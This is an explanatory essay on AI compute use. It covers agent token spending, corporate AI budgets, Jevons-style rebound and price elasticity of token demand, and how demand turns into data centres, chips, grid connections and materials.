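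Real agents often do worse than this smooth curve. When Bai and colleagues compared a model's four runs on the same fault, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This does not prove that a larger budget is useless, since a run may be long because it is going badly. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tested newer models on 119 scientific programming tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 48 per cent, with a moderate number of tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used more input and scored 42 per cent. Because these are different models, the result mainly shows that a better model can make up for less computing.

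Carlini's compiler is a clearer case of extra effort ceasing to help. The agents made steady progress while they had many separate failures to fix. When they had to compile Linux, a single huge program, all 16 kept hitting the same fault and overwriting one another's repairs, so 16 agents did no better than one. Carlini redesigned the tests, which let them make progress again. Later the compiler came close to the limits of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do, and new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining defects but only partly succeeded.

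The evidence from ordinary workplaces is harder to interpret. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they submitted only about 10 per cent more commits (recorded changes to the code). But commits leave out research, planning and design, and staff in technical roles reported using agents for work other than writing code in nearly nine out of ten of their evaluations. So some of the extra tokens probably went to useful work that the commits don't show.

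Many requests set off little work because a short answer is enough. A tenant who wants three sentences about a landlord's letter, for example, gains little from an hour of reasoning. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that only 22 per cent of exchanges with ChatGPT in one week of June 2026 used any tool, such as web search. Fewer than 1 per cent of people on personal plans had used the coding agent Codex in the previous four weeks.

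That small group nonetheless accounted for 16.5 per cent of the output tokens that people on personal plans received from the two products. The average Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT. Wiesner and colleagues seem to be wrong about most requests, but right about hard problems whose answers are valuable and easy to check. A small number of those problems can require more output than a very large number of short answers.

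### Spending inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own researchers show how much computing people use when they face few limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day through agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

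Growth has come in bursts. On OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's use was near zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It stayed level into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Monthly doubling cannot last long, because a year of it would multiply use by 4,096 and take the median researcher to about $2.5 million a day.

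These researchers are also unusual. OpenAI places no limit on how much AI its staff may use, and each additional use costs the company little. The staff know the models well, share techniques, and do work closely related to the systems they are building. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, write that the company's use is "not representative of the typical organization today". Anthropic's figures for companies that use Claude Code are far lower, averaging about $13 per developer per active day, with nine in ten users below $30. OpenAI's median researcher uses about 46 times the $13 average.

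International Business Times UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) reports that some Meta staff competed on a leaderboard of the heaviest users, and that agents were reportedly left running for hours to consume tokens. The article also describes work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that most of the organisations it spoke to now have AI budgets. Some allow each employee $250 or $500 a month, and a few technology companies allow about $2,000. OpenAI's median researcher, at $600 a day, would use up $2,000 in less than four days.

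### What sets the limit on one request

The wording of a request affects how much computing it uses. Anthropic warns that "improve this codebase" will make Claude Code scan widely, while a request to add one check to one named function lets it read very little. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful specification can cut token use substantially on some coding tasks. But a clear request can still use an enormous amount of computing, as the Navier–Stokes problem did. Wording can lower the average use per request, but it does not establish B, the most that a request can use.

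Much of B depends on product design. Developers of AI tools decide how long a model may reason, how many times an agent may retry and whether it may start other agents. Anthropic switches agent teams off by default. Claude Code summarises a long conversation as it approaches a set length, which keeps the repeated input from growing without limit. Subscribers have usage allowances that reset every five hours and every week, although some can pay to continue.

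A deadline limits the work a request can set off only if the number of agents is also limited. If A agents work for D hours and each writes r tokens an hour, the output is A × D × r tokens. In the Navier–Stokes run, r was about 148,000. At that rate, a single agent could have written 13 million tokens by the 88-hour deadline, while the run's 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion.

Where the product and the deadline leave room, the budget limits how much computing a request can use. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) reports that the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, with a procedure for asking for more. One very large request could use the whole allowance. A dollar limit also loosely limits computing, because M dollars buys M/p tokens at p dollars per token.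 If the price halves, the same $1,500 buys twice as many tokens, and B can double without any change in Uber's rules or in what its engineers ask for.

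## What happens to the total when each request gets cheaper

If token prices halve because each token needs half as much computing, an Uber engineer who still spends the full allowance uses as much chip time and electricity as before. An engineer who needs only a few more tokens will use less, and one who persuades a manager to raise the allowance will use more. How cheaper requests affect the total depends on which response is typical.

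### Jevons and the condition for backfire

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal than ever, even though steam engines had become far more efficient. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) describes two effects. Better engines needed less coal for each unit of factory output, but they also made cloth, transport and other goods cheaper, so people bought more of them and factories ran more engines. Coal use rose because the growth in output outweighed the saving per unit.

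Rebound is the share of an expected saving that is lost in this way. When it exceeds 100 per cent, total resource use rises, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox.

Whether backfire occurs depends on the price elasticity, ε, which is the percentage rise in use for each one per cent fall in price. If ε is constant, use S varies with price p as p^(−ε). Let η be efficiency, meaning the number of tokens that one unit of a resource can produce. If the price falls in step with efficiency, p varies as 1/η, and S therefore varies as η^ε. The resource needed is use divided by efficiency:

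R = S/η, which varies as η^(ε − 1).

The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles. Without any response from users, resource use would halve.

| ε | Use | Resource use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 130% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 300% |

The engineer with a fixed allowance has an elasticity of 1. Total spending, p × S, also varies as η^(ε − 1), so it rises and falls with resource use. If prices track costs and nothing else changes, efficiency gains backfire and increase resource use only when the lower price makes customers spend more in total.

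After efficiency doubles once, resource use differs little whether ε is 0.9 or 1.1. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, resource use would have halved if ε were 0.9 and doubled if it were 1.1.

Assuming a constant ε is convenient but doubtful over such a large range. In one of Hull and Sattath's examples, backfire is temporary. The demand curve is a straight line, on which people buy one unit at a price of 1 and would take only four if units were free. At the starting price ε is 3, so efficiency gains initially increase resource use. Resource use is up by a third when efficiency has improved by half, returns to its original level when efficiency has tripled, and falls to 37 per cent of that level after a tenfold gain.

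### When the price does not follow efficiency

The formula assumes that customers receive the whole benefit of an efficiency gain as a lower price. Sometimes they receive much of it quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI, having made its serving systems more efficient, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent only three weeks after launch. But OpenAI also faced competition from cheaper Chinese models, so part of the cuts may have come out of its profit margin. A price cut that comes out of margin saves no computing per token, so any extra use it brings adds to resource use, however small ε is.

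An efficiency gain can also reduce only part of the cost. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the price of a token, and a new chip halves the electricity needed per token but costs as much as the old one. The price falls by 5 per cent. If ε is 1.2, token use rises by about 6 per cent, and total electricity use still falls by 47 per cent. Backfire in electricity use is much more likely when an improvement reduces the whole cost, as a smaller model does by needing less power and fewer chips.

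Hull and Sattath reach a similar result for a cryptocurrency that pays its miners for useful calculations, such as those AI models need, instead of for calculations that only secure the currency. The mining reward subsidises useful calculation, which makes it cheaper and increases demand for it. If electricity is the only cost and the reward is small, switching to this kind of mining raises total electricity use when ε is above 1. If electricity makes up 80 per cent of the cost of the old mining but only 40 per cent of the cost of useful calculation, ε has to be above 2 for total use to rise.

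Tokens may be a small part of what a job costs the customer. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) discusses Jev, an AI evaluation tool named with the Jevons paradox in mind. It argues that what matters is the total cost of a usable evaluation, including fitting it into a process and reviewing the result. Suppose that checking a contract takes $1 of tokens and $50 of a lawyer's time. If each check needed half the computing and the token price halved as a result, the total would fall by about 1 per cent. Even with a demand elasticity of 2, the firm would order only about 2 per cent more checks, and the computing it used would fall by almost half. A model reliable enough to save the lawyer half an hour could increase demand far more, even if token prices stayed the same.

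### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The formula covers only direct rebound, in which people use more of the thing that became cheaper. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) describes two wider kinds. Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the saved money on something else, as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car puts the fuel savings towards a flight. Economy-wide rebound occurs when an innovation changes what many industries produce, as the steam engine and electricity did.

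Luccioni and colleagues argue that most of the debate about AI and the environment misses these wider effects. They say efficiency alone can't guarantee that AI's footprint will level off and then shrink, as some engineers expect it to when chips and models improve, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, regulation and people's habits. As an example of direct rebound, they cite Nvidia, which shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation was more efficient. For indirect rebound, they cite smart speakers and kitchen appliances, and people replacing phones that can't run new AI features.

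Efficiency and resource use rose together in these examples, but the examples do not show how much of the increase in resource use was caused by efficiency. Nvidia might have sold just as many chips without the efficiency gains, because models had become more useful. Some wider effects also reduce harm. Luccioni and colleagues cite a Google finding that navigation with AI cut emissions by an average of 3.4 per cent. They also note that technology companies' long-term contracts for renewable power help developers build new wind and solar farms.

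*The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, an IMF working paper by Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026), found that the more efficiently the world uses resources, the more it uses in total. It also found that global consumption of every energy source and material has grown over time, except for sheep's wool, asbestos and mercury.

Oman and colleagues think prices are only part of the explanation. Energy sources and materials also depend on one another, so a new one tends to add to the old ones instead of replacing them. A country can switch to clean electricity, for example, but the goods and infrastructure that use it still require steel, cement and plastics made with fossil fuels. The researchers also think market power, trade arrangements and finance steer investment in ways that keep fossil fuels in use.

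They call the pattern an observation, not an economic law, which seems right because population and incomes grew enormously over the same period, and both would have raised resource use even without efficiency gains. The correlation is good evidence that efficiency gains have rarely been enough to reduce a global total, but it can't show how much less the world would have used without them.

### How much use responds to price

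*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how AI use responds to price. The paper uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and the request-routing service OpenRouter, but its elasticities come from OpenRouter alone. Several companies may sell access to the same open-source model at different prices that change over time. Demirer and colleagues compared each company's price with the number of tokens it served each day, using more than 32,000 daily observations.

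Comparing all the models gave an ε of 0.55. That figure is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing only companies that offered the same model gave 1.08. Also accounting for lasting differences between companies and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11. This last estimate had a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5.

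An elasticity of 1.11 would mean a slight backfire by the formula, but Demirer and colleagues concluded that there is little scope for backfire in the short run, because their figure includes customers who switch between sellers. Suppose two companies each serve 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 per cent, and customers who use 11 million tokens a day switch to it from the other. The company that cut its price sees an elasticity of 1.1, but the total has not changed, so the elasticity of the market is zero. OpenRouter's software adds to this switching by choosing a seller for many customers, partly on price.

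The study doesn't establish how falling prices affect use in the long run. A firm may need months to decide that cheaper tokens justify a new product, and daily price changes can't capture that delayed response. Demirer and colleagues suggest that prices falling year after year may lead to much more use. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in 2026. It uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer includes the elasticity.

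OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a half-price sale on two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI also cut its own prices three days into the sale, so for most of it Terra cost 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and that of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose by only 11 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

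Switching inflates these numbers too. Terra and Luna went from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter, and about three-quarters of that gain came out of other companies' share. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so this alone does not show whether the total grew. But OpenRouter also says that OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, so total tokens on OpenRouter can have grown by no more than about 15 per cent. Sol grew by 11 per cent without a discount, so the sale may have added very little to the total. The comparison with Sol is imperfect, though, because some of its users may have moved to the cheaper models.

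The prices of Terra and Luna doubled when the offer ended, but their average daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the offer. OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Some of them may have tested the models during the offer and then moved big jobs to them. A price cut can evidently affect use after it ends, which makes the long-run effect difficult to measure.

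Business spending in 2026 suggests that demand is not very elastic. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. In August, the top 1 per cent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent. If the demand curve is fixed, a fall in spending after a fall in price means that ε is below 1. However, one month is weak evidence, and part of the price drop came from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from the same models getting cheaper. The top spenders' token use could still have grown, because each dollar bought about 70 per cent more tokens in September than in March.

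Cloud computing has a longer record. Hull and Sattath found three estimates of price elasticity for virtual machines, computers that customers rent over the internet. The highest, 1.2, comes from Jiang, Lee and Zomaya's *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* and is for Amazon's public cloud in 2013. The same paper found that buyers of physical servers hardly responded to price. A 2026 study put the averages for different groups of virtual machines between 0.63 and 0.94. A 2025 study found about 0.5 in a market that included "spot" machines, spare capacity that the provider sells cheaply and can take back.

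| Market | ε | Resource use if efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud machines, including spot | about 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Cloud machines, by group | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Open-source AI models, by seller | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Amazon's public cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The 2013 figure may be high because the market was young and many firms were moving to the cloud for the first time while prices were falling. The AI market is also young. The estimates suggest that rebound is large, probably more than half of the expected saving, but they do not establish backfire, in which rebound exceeds the entire saving. None of them measures how global AI use responds to price over several years.

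### Cheaper tokens and heavier workflows

The strongest theoretical case for backfire comes from Zhang and Zhang (2026). In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, they argue that when prices fall, firms redesign their work as well as buying more of the same requests. A firm that would send the model one short question at a high price can afford, at a lower price, an agent that reasons at length, looks things up and checks its answer, so each piece of finished work takes many more tokens.

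In their model, a firm chooses how complex to make its AI workflow. More complexity improves the result, but by less with each step, while the number of tokens rises steadily. The firm adds complexity until the next improvement is worth no more than the tokens it costs. When tokens get cheaper, that point moves further out. The elasticity then has two parts:

ε = (response of output) + (response of tokens per unit of output).

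Suppose a 1 per cent fall in price leads firms to produce 0.6 per cent more work and to use 0.6 per cent more tokens on each piece. Neither response alone would cause backfire, but together they give an elasticity of 1.2.

Zhang and Zhang prove that when tokens get cheaper, total spending on them rises if complexity responds strongly enough. The proof doesn't establish how strong that response really is, and they tested the idea only in a computer simulation of four companies selling models and 50 firms buying from them. When they halved the token price, the simulated firms increased the depth of their reasoning by 45 per cent, memory by 38 per cent and tool use by 25 per cent. The elasticity was 1.42.

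Zhang and Zhang describe the simulation as an empirical validation, but it contains no observations of real firms responding to a price cut. They built the response into the model, and its size depends on values they chose, such as the assumption that an advanced workflow uses ten times as much computing as a simple one. The figure of 1.42 is also ambiguous. If it is a ratio of ordinary percentages, halving the price raised use by 71 per cent and total spending fell. If the percentages are measured from the midpoint, as is usual in economics for large changes, use rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and spending rose by 40 per cent. Zhang and Zhang presumably mean the midpoint version, because they report higher spending.

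Lower prices can plausibly lead people to use AI more. When OpenAI cut its prices, it said customers could now afford to run jobs such as large-scale document analysis much more widely. In coding, the agents that Bai and colleagues tested used over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat. But developers also moved from chats to agents because the agents had begun to work. A price cut in 2022 would not have produced the same change, because the models of that time could not do the job.

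### Data centres in the 2010s

Between 2010 and 2018, data centres became so much more efficient that the 6.5-fold rise in computing cited by Wiesner and colleagues took only about 6 per cent more electricity. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that alarming forecasts of electricity use from the dot-com boom of the early 2000s never came true, partly because the forecasters had poor data and underestimated how much data centres would improve.

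This record shows that computing can grow a lot without a large increase in electricity use, but it does not show that rebound was small. The figures imply that the electricity needed for each unit of computing fell by about 84 per cent. If the amount of computing had stayed the same, total electricity use would have fallen by the same percentage. Instead, computing grew enough to cancel the entire saving and raise electricity use slightly.

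With these figures, the formula gives an ε of about 1.03 if falling cost was the only reason for the growth. But people also bought smartphones and began to stream films during those years, so they would have used more computing even at constant prices. The true elasticity was therefore probably below 1.

*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) gives less reassuring figures, with a 340 per cent rise in data-centre workload and a 20 to 70 per cent rise in energy use. The same calculation gives an apparent elasticity of 1.1 to 1.6, again assuming that lower cost was the only cause of the growth in workload. The range is wide because nobody knows the energy total precisely.

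In the 2010s, companies saved energy by closing small, wasteful server rooms and moving the work to huge data centres with much more efficient cooling. Some of those savings will be hard to repeat, because removing cooling and other building overheads altogether would save only about 8 per cent of the energy for Google's median Gemini prompt. Further gains have to come mainly from chips, models and software. Past gains from these have been very large, including Google's 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt, but further ones depend on continued research.

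### Cheaper requests and new demand

A fall in price moves people along an existing demand curve, because they want more tokens at the lower price. The whole curve can also shift, so that people want more tokens at every price. This happens when models gain new abilities, new users arrive or software makers build AI into more products. With A standing for everything except price that affects demand,

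S varies as A × p^(−ε), and R varies as A × η^(ε − 1).

Google's monthly token count rose nearly sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If prices halved over that year, in step with efficiency, and ε was 1.1, cheaper tokens would have increased use 2.1-fold. A would also have had to grow by a factor of about 3.3 to produce a sevenfold rise. More of the growth would have come from new abilities, users and products than from lower prices.

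In the same example, if people had ignored the lower price, the shift alone would have raised token use 3.3-fold. Because each token needed half as much computing, resource use would have risen 1.6-fold. With an elasticity of 1.1, resource use rises 3.5-fold. Rebound therefore makes resource use more than twice what it would have been if people had not responded to the lower price, even though an elasticity of 1.1 is barely enough for backfire.

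It is hard to say which price to use when measuring how demand responds to cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens, because customers used the savings to buy better models. The median score of the models they used, on an index of ability, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* describes firms "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", in a passage that the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes. Almost all of the year's growth was therefore a shift in demand if price is measured per token, but much of it could have been a response to falling prices if price is measured for a given level of ability.

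Usage after new model releases gives some further evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to the total instead. After most major releases, OpenRouter's total kept growing along its trend. Demand may grow gradually as developers find uses for existing models, and part of that growth may be a delayed response to earlier price cuts.

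Rebound keeps resource use growing only while efficiency keeps improving. Luccioni and colleagues cite Koomey's law, which says that computing's energy efficiency has historically doubled about every 1.57 years. If prices fell at the same rate and nothing else changed, an elasticity of 1.1 would make resource use grow by about 4.5 per cent a year and double in about 16 years. An elasticity of 1.2 would give growth of about 9 per cent a year. At 0.9, resource use would shrink. These growth rates are far too slow to explain recent growth in AI, and they might not last, since elasticity may fall as people grow richer. A cap on a region's electricity use would also hold the total down, whatever the elasticity.

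If efficiency stopped improving, nothing would push prices down further, and rebound would stop adding to demand once users had adjusted. Demand could still grow as models gained new abilities and users, but every doubling of use would take twice as many chips and twice the electricity.

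## How demand becomes data centres, power plants and mines

When the tenant asks a chatbot to summarise the landlord's letter, the request runs on a machine that a company ordered at least a year earlier, in a building that developers planned before that. One more request today uses a little more electricity or makes another request wait. Companies build new capacity for the requests they expect in later years, and the lenders, chip makers, grid operators and mining companies they depend on also have to act on forecasts.

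Some of the steps take far longer than others, though many overlap. These are typical times:

| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Booking computing capacity | AI developers and cloud companies | 12–18 months ahead |
| Building a memory-chip factory | Chip makers | about 2 years |
| Getting a transformer | Equipment makers | 2–3 years |
| Building a wind or solar farm | Power companies and planning authorities | 1–5 years |
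| Getting a gas turbine | Turbine makers | about 5 years |
| Connecting to the grid | Grid operators and regulators | 5–10 years in many places |
| Opening a copper mine | Mining companies and governments | often over 10 years |

### Forecasts, contracts and borrowed money

The best view of the first step comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that this capacity "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". If customers sent more requests in a given month, Anthropic mostly earned more from the same machines.

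Fast growth makes such forecasts risky. A company that expects its computing needs to triple every year, and orders machines 18 months ahead, must order enough to reach 5.2 times today's capacity. If its needs only double each year, 46 per cent of its machines will be idle. If they quadruple, it will be able to meet only about two-thirds of demand.

AI data centres cost more than most AI companies can pay from their own revenue. A leading one costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its chips. The International Energy Agency's research summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects a 75 per cent rise in 2026. Even these companies increasingly have to borrow, so the pace of building also depends on what lenders and shareholders believe about future demand.

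UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes how three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will spend $63 billion on chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027. Broadcom has promised to cover up to about $43 billion of the loss if Anthropic stops paying, so the lenders are relying partly on a chip supplier that profits from the sale.

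### Chips and memory

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

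This figure describes new sales. The total stock of AI computing power grew faster in 2025, roughly tripling. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate, because the stock is made up of past sales.

Chip makers have to judge whether the boom will last long enough to pay for a new factory. Memory is currently one of the components in shortest supply. In 2023 the leading AI chips came with less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory each, and by 2027 they will have more than 1,000. A gigabyte of this memory also takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

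Analysts think current memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA expects companies to add 120 gigawatts of data centres by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. That is a little over 20 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, so even the agency's central projection would use most of what memory production can support.

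### Grid connections and power plants

The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 1,000 in 2030, which is growth of about 16 per cent a year. AI data centres account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency's previous projection for 2030 was 950 terawatt-hours.

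The projected growth of 16 per cent is much slower than that of chip sales, which multiply by 2.5 every year. This is partly because newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity, and because most data-centre electricity still goes to ordinary computing, which grows slowly. The projection also assumes that AI's growth will slow. The IEA found that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, but expects it to triple by 2030, or grow by about 25 per cent a year. If it kept growing by 50 per cent a year, it would rise from about 150 terawatt-hours in 2025 to more than 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030.

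The IEA expects the slowdown mainly because equipment is scarce. Its projections start from forecasts of server shipments and so depend more on what factories and grids can deliver than on how many requests people will want to send.

A new data centre usually needs a grid connection. The grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the load, and regulators decide who pays for any new ones. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres, but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases from others.

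Requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide to how much companies will build. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The Texas grid has never supplied more than 85 gigawatts at once, and the world's data centres have a total capacity of about 120. Developers unsure of approval have good reason to apply early, and perhaps in several places, so a shortage of connections can make the queue longer.

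Data centres also use less than their full capacity. If 120 gigawatts of capacity ran at full power all year, it would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours, more than twice what data centres used in 2025. Developers often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over time. But the grid operator has to plan for the peak, so it may build lines and power plants for demand that arrives late or not at all.

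Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. Some US developers install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its load, partly because AI work causes sharp swings in power use. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, whereas Tom's Hardware reports about 180 gigawatts of on-site power planned or under construction in the US.

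Technology companies sign many contracts for renewable power, but coal and gas supply about 60 per cent of the electricity that data centres use. The IEA expects data centres' emissions from these fuels to rise by 70 per cent by 2030. A gas plant can run for decades, so one built because of a forecast of AI demand made in 2026 could still be producing emissions long after the chips it was meant to power have been scrapped.

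### Copper, helium, water and land

Copper carries electricity from the substation to the racks. Assuming each megawatt of data centre takes 30 tonnes, the 120 gigawatts that the IEA expects by 2030 would take 3.6 million tonnes. Over four years that is 900,000 tonnes a year, or about 4 per cent of the roughly 23 million tonnes that the world mines annually. New power lines would add to this. Mining companies would notice the extra demand, but they decide whether to open a mine based much more on expected sales for buildings, vehicles and ordinary grids.

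Helium comes from far fewer places. Chip makers use it to cool their equipment and keep it clean, and nothing else works as well for making the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Prices rose sharply, and chip makers drew on their stocks. Most helium is a by-product of natural gas production, so higher prices do not quickly increase supply.

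Elsworth and colleagues estimated that cooling takes 0.26 millilitres of water for the median Gemini prompt, so a billion such prompts a day would use about 260 cubic metres, a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool. At the same ratio of water to electricity, all the world's data centres would have used about half a cubic kilometre in 2025, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. These estimates leave out water used by power stations and chip factories, and the global comparison doesn't show whether a dry district has enough water to supply a large data centre.

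Data centres take up little land for the computing they hold. By 2027, one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The solar farms, power lines and mines that supply a data centre may well take up more land than the data centre itself.

### Whether capacity keeps up with requests

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing only 3.4-fold. To project capacity, it started from its estimate of how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run one fixed model, and extended two trends. The chips' total calculating power was growing 3.4-fold a year, and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data, was growing 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower trend limits how fast capacity can grow. For demand, Epoch AI used Google's token counts and an estimate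 of the world total, and estimated that both were growing around tenfold a year.

The tenfold figure may be too high, since Google's count rose less than sevenfold in the year to May 2026. A bigger problem is that both demand figures count tokens that companies actually served. If companies served ten times as many tokens with 3.4 times the capacity, the rest must have come from smaller models, better software, idle machines or chips previously used for research. Epoch's capacity estimate leaves these out because it keeps the model fixed. Epoch points out that nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind the counts.

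So the comparison can't prove a shortage, but it does show that companies need large efficiency gains every year to keep up. Some of these gains come with new hardware, because recent chips suit long requests particularly well. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general.

Prices are better evidence that capacity is short. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times. In the third quarter it also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual cost, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports.

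### How much of the building serves requests

Companies may be short of chips for requests partly because they use so many for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, the computing used to answer requests. These figures come from press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, include forecasts for the last quarter of that year, and leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

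By 2025 the balance had shifted, and OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but has not disclosed how it will divide that between the two. Epoch AI also collected figures for Anthropic and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

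| Company and period | Serving requests | Research and training | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to $3.0 billion | at least $5.9 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 79% |
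| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 95% |

The 2026 figures for Anthropic are the best in the table because they come from its accounts, as analysed by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving paying customers' requests, and at most about 7 per cent to serving free users. The rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The amended accounts of November show that it spent another $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter.

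Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Research, training and internal use account for about 70 per cent of the increase, and paying customers' requests for only about a fifth. Over the same period, revenue grew 14-fold, while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold.

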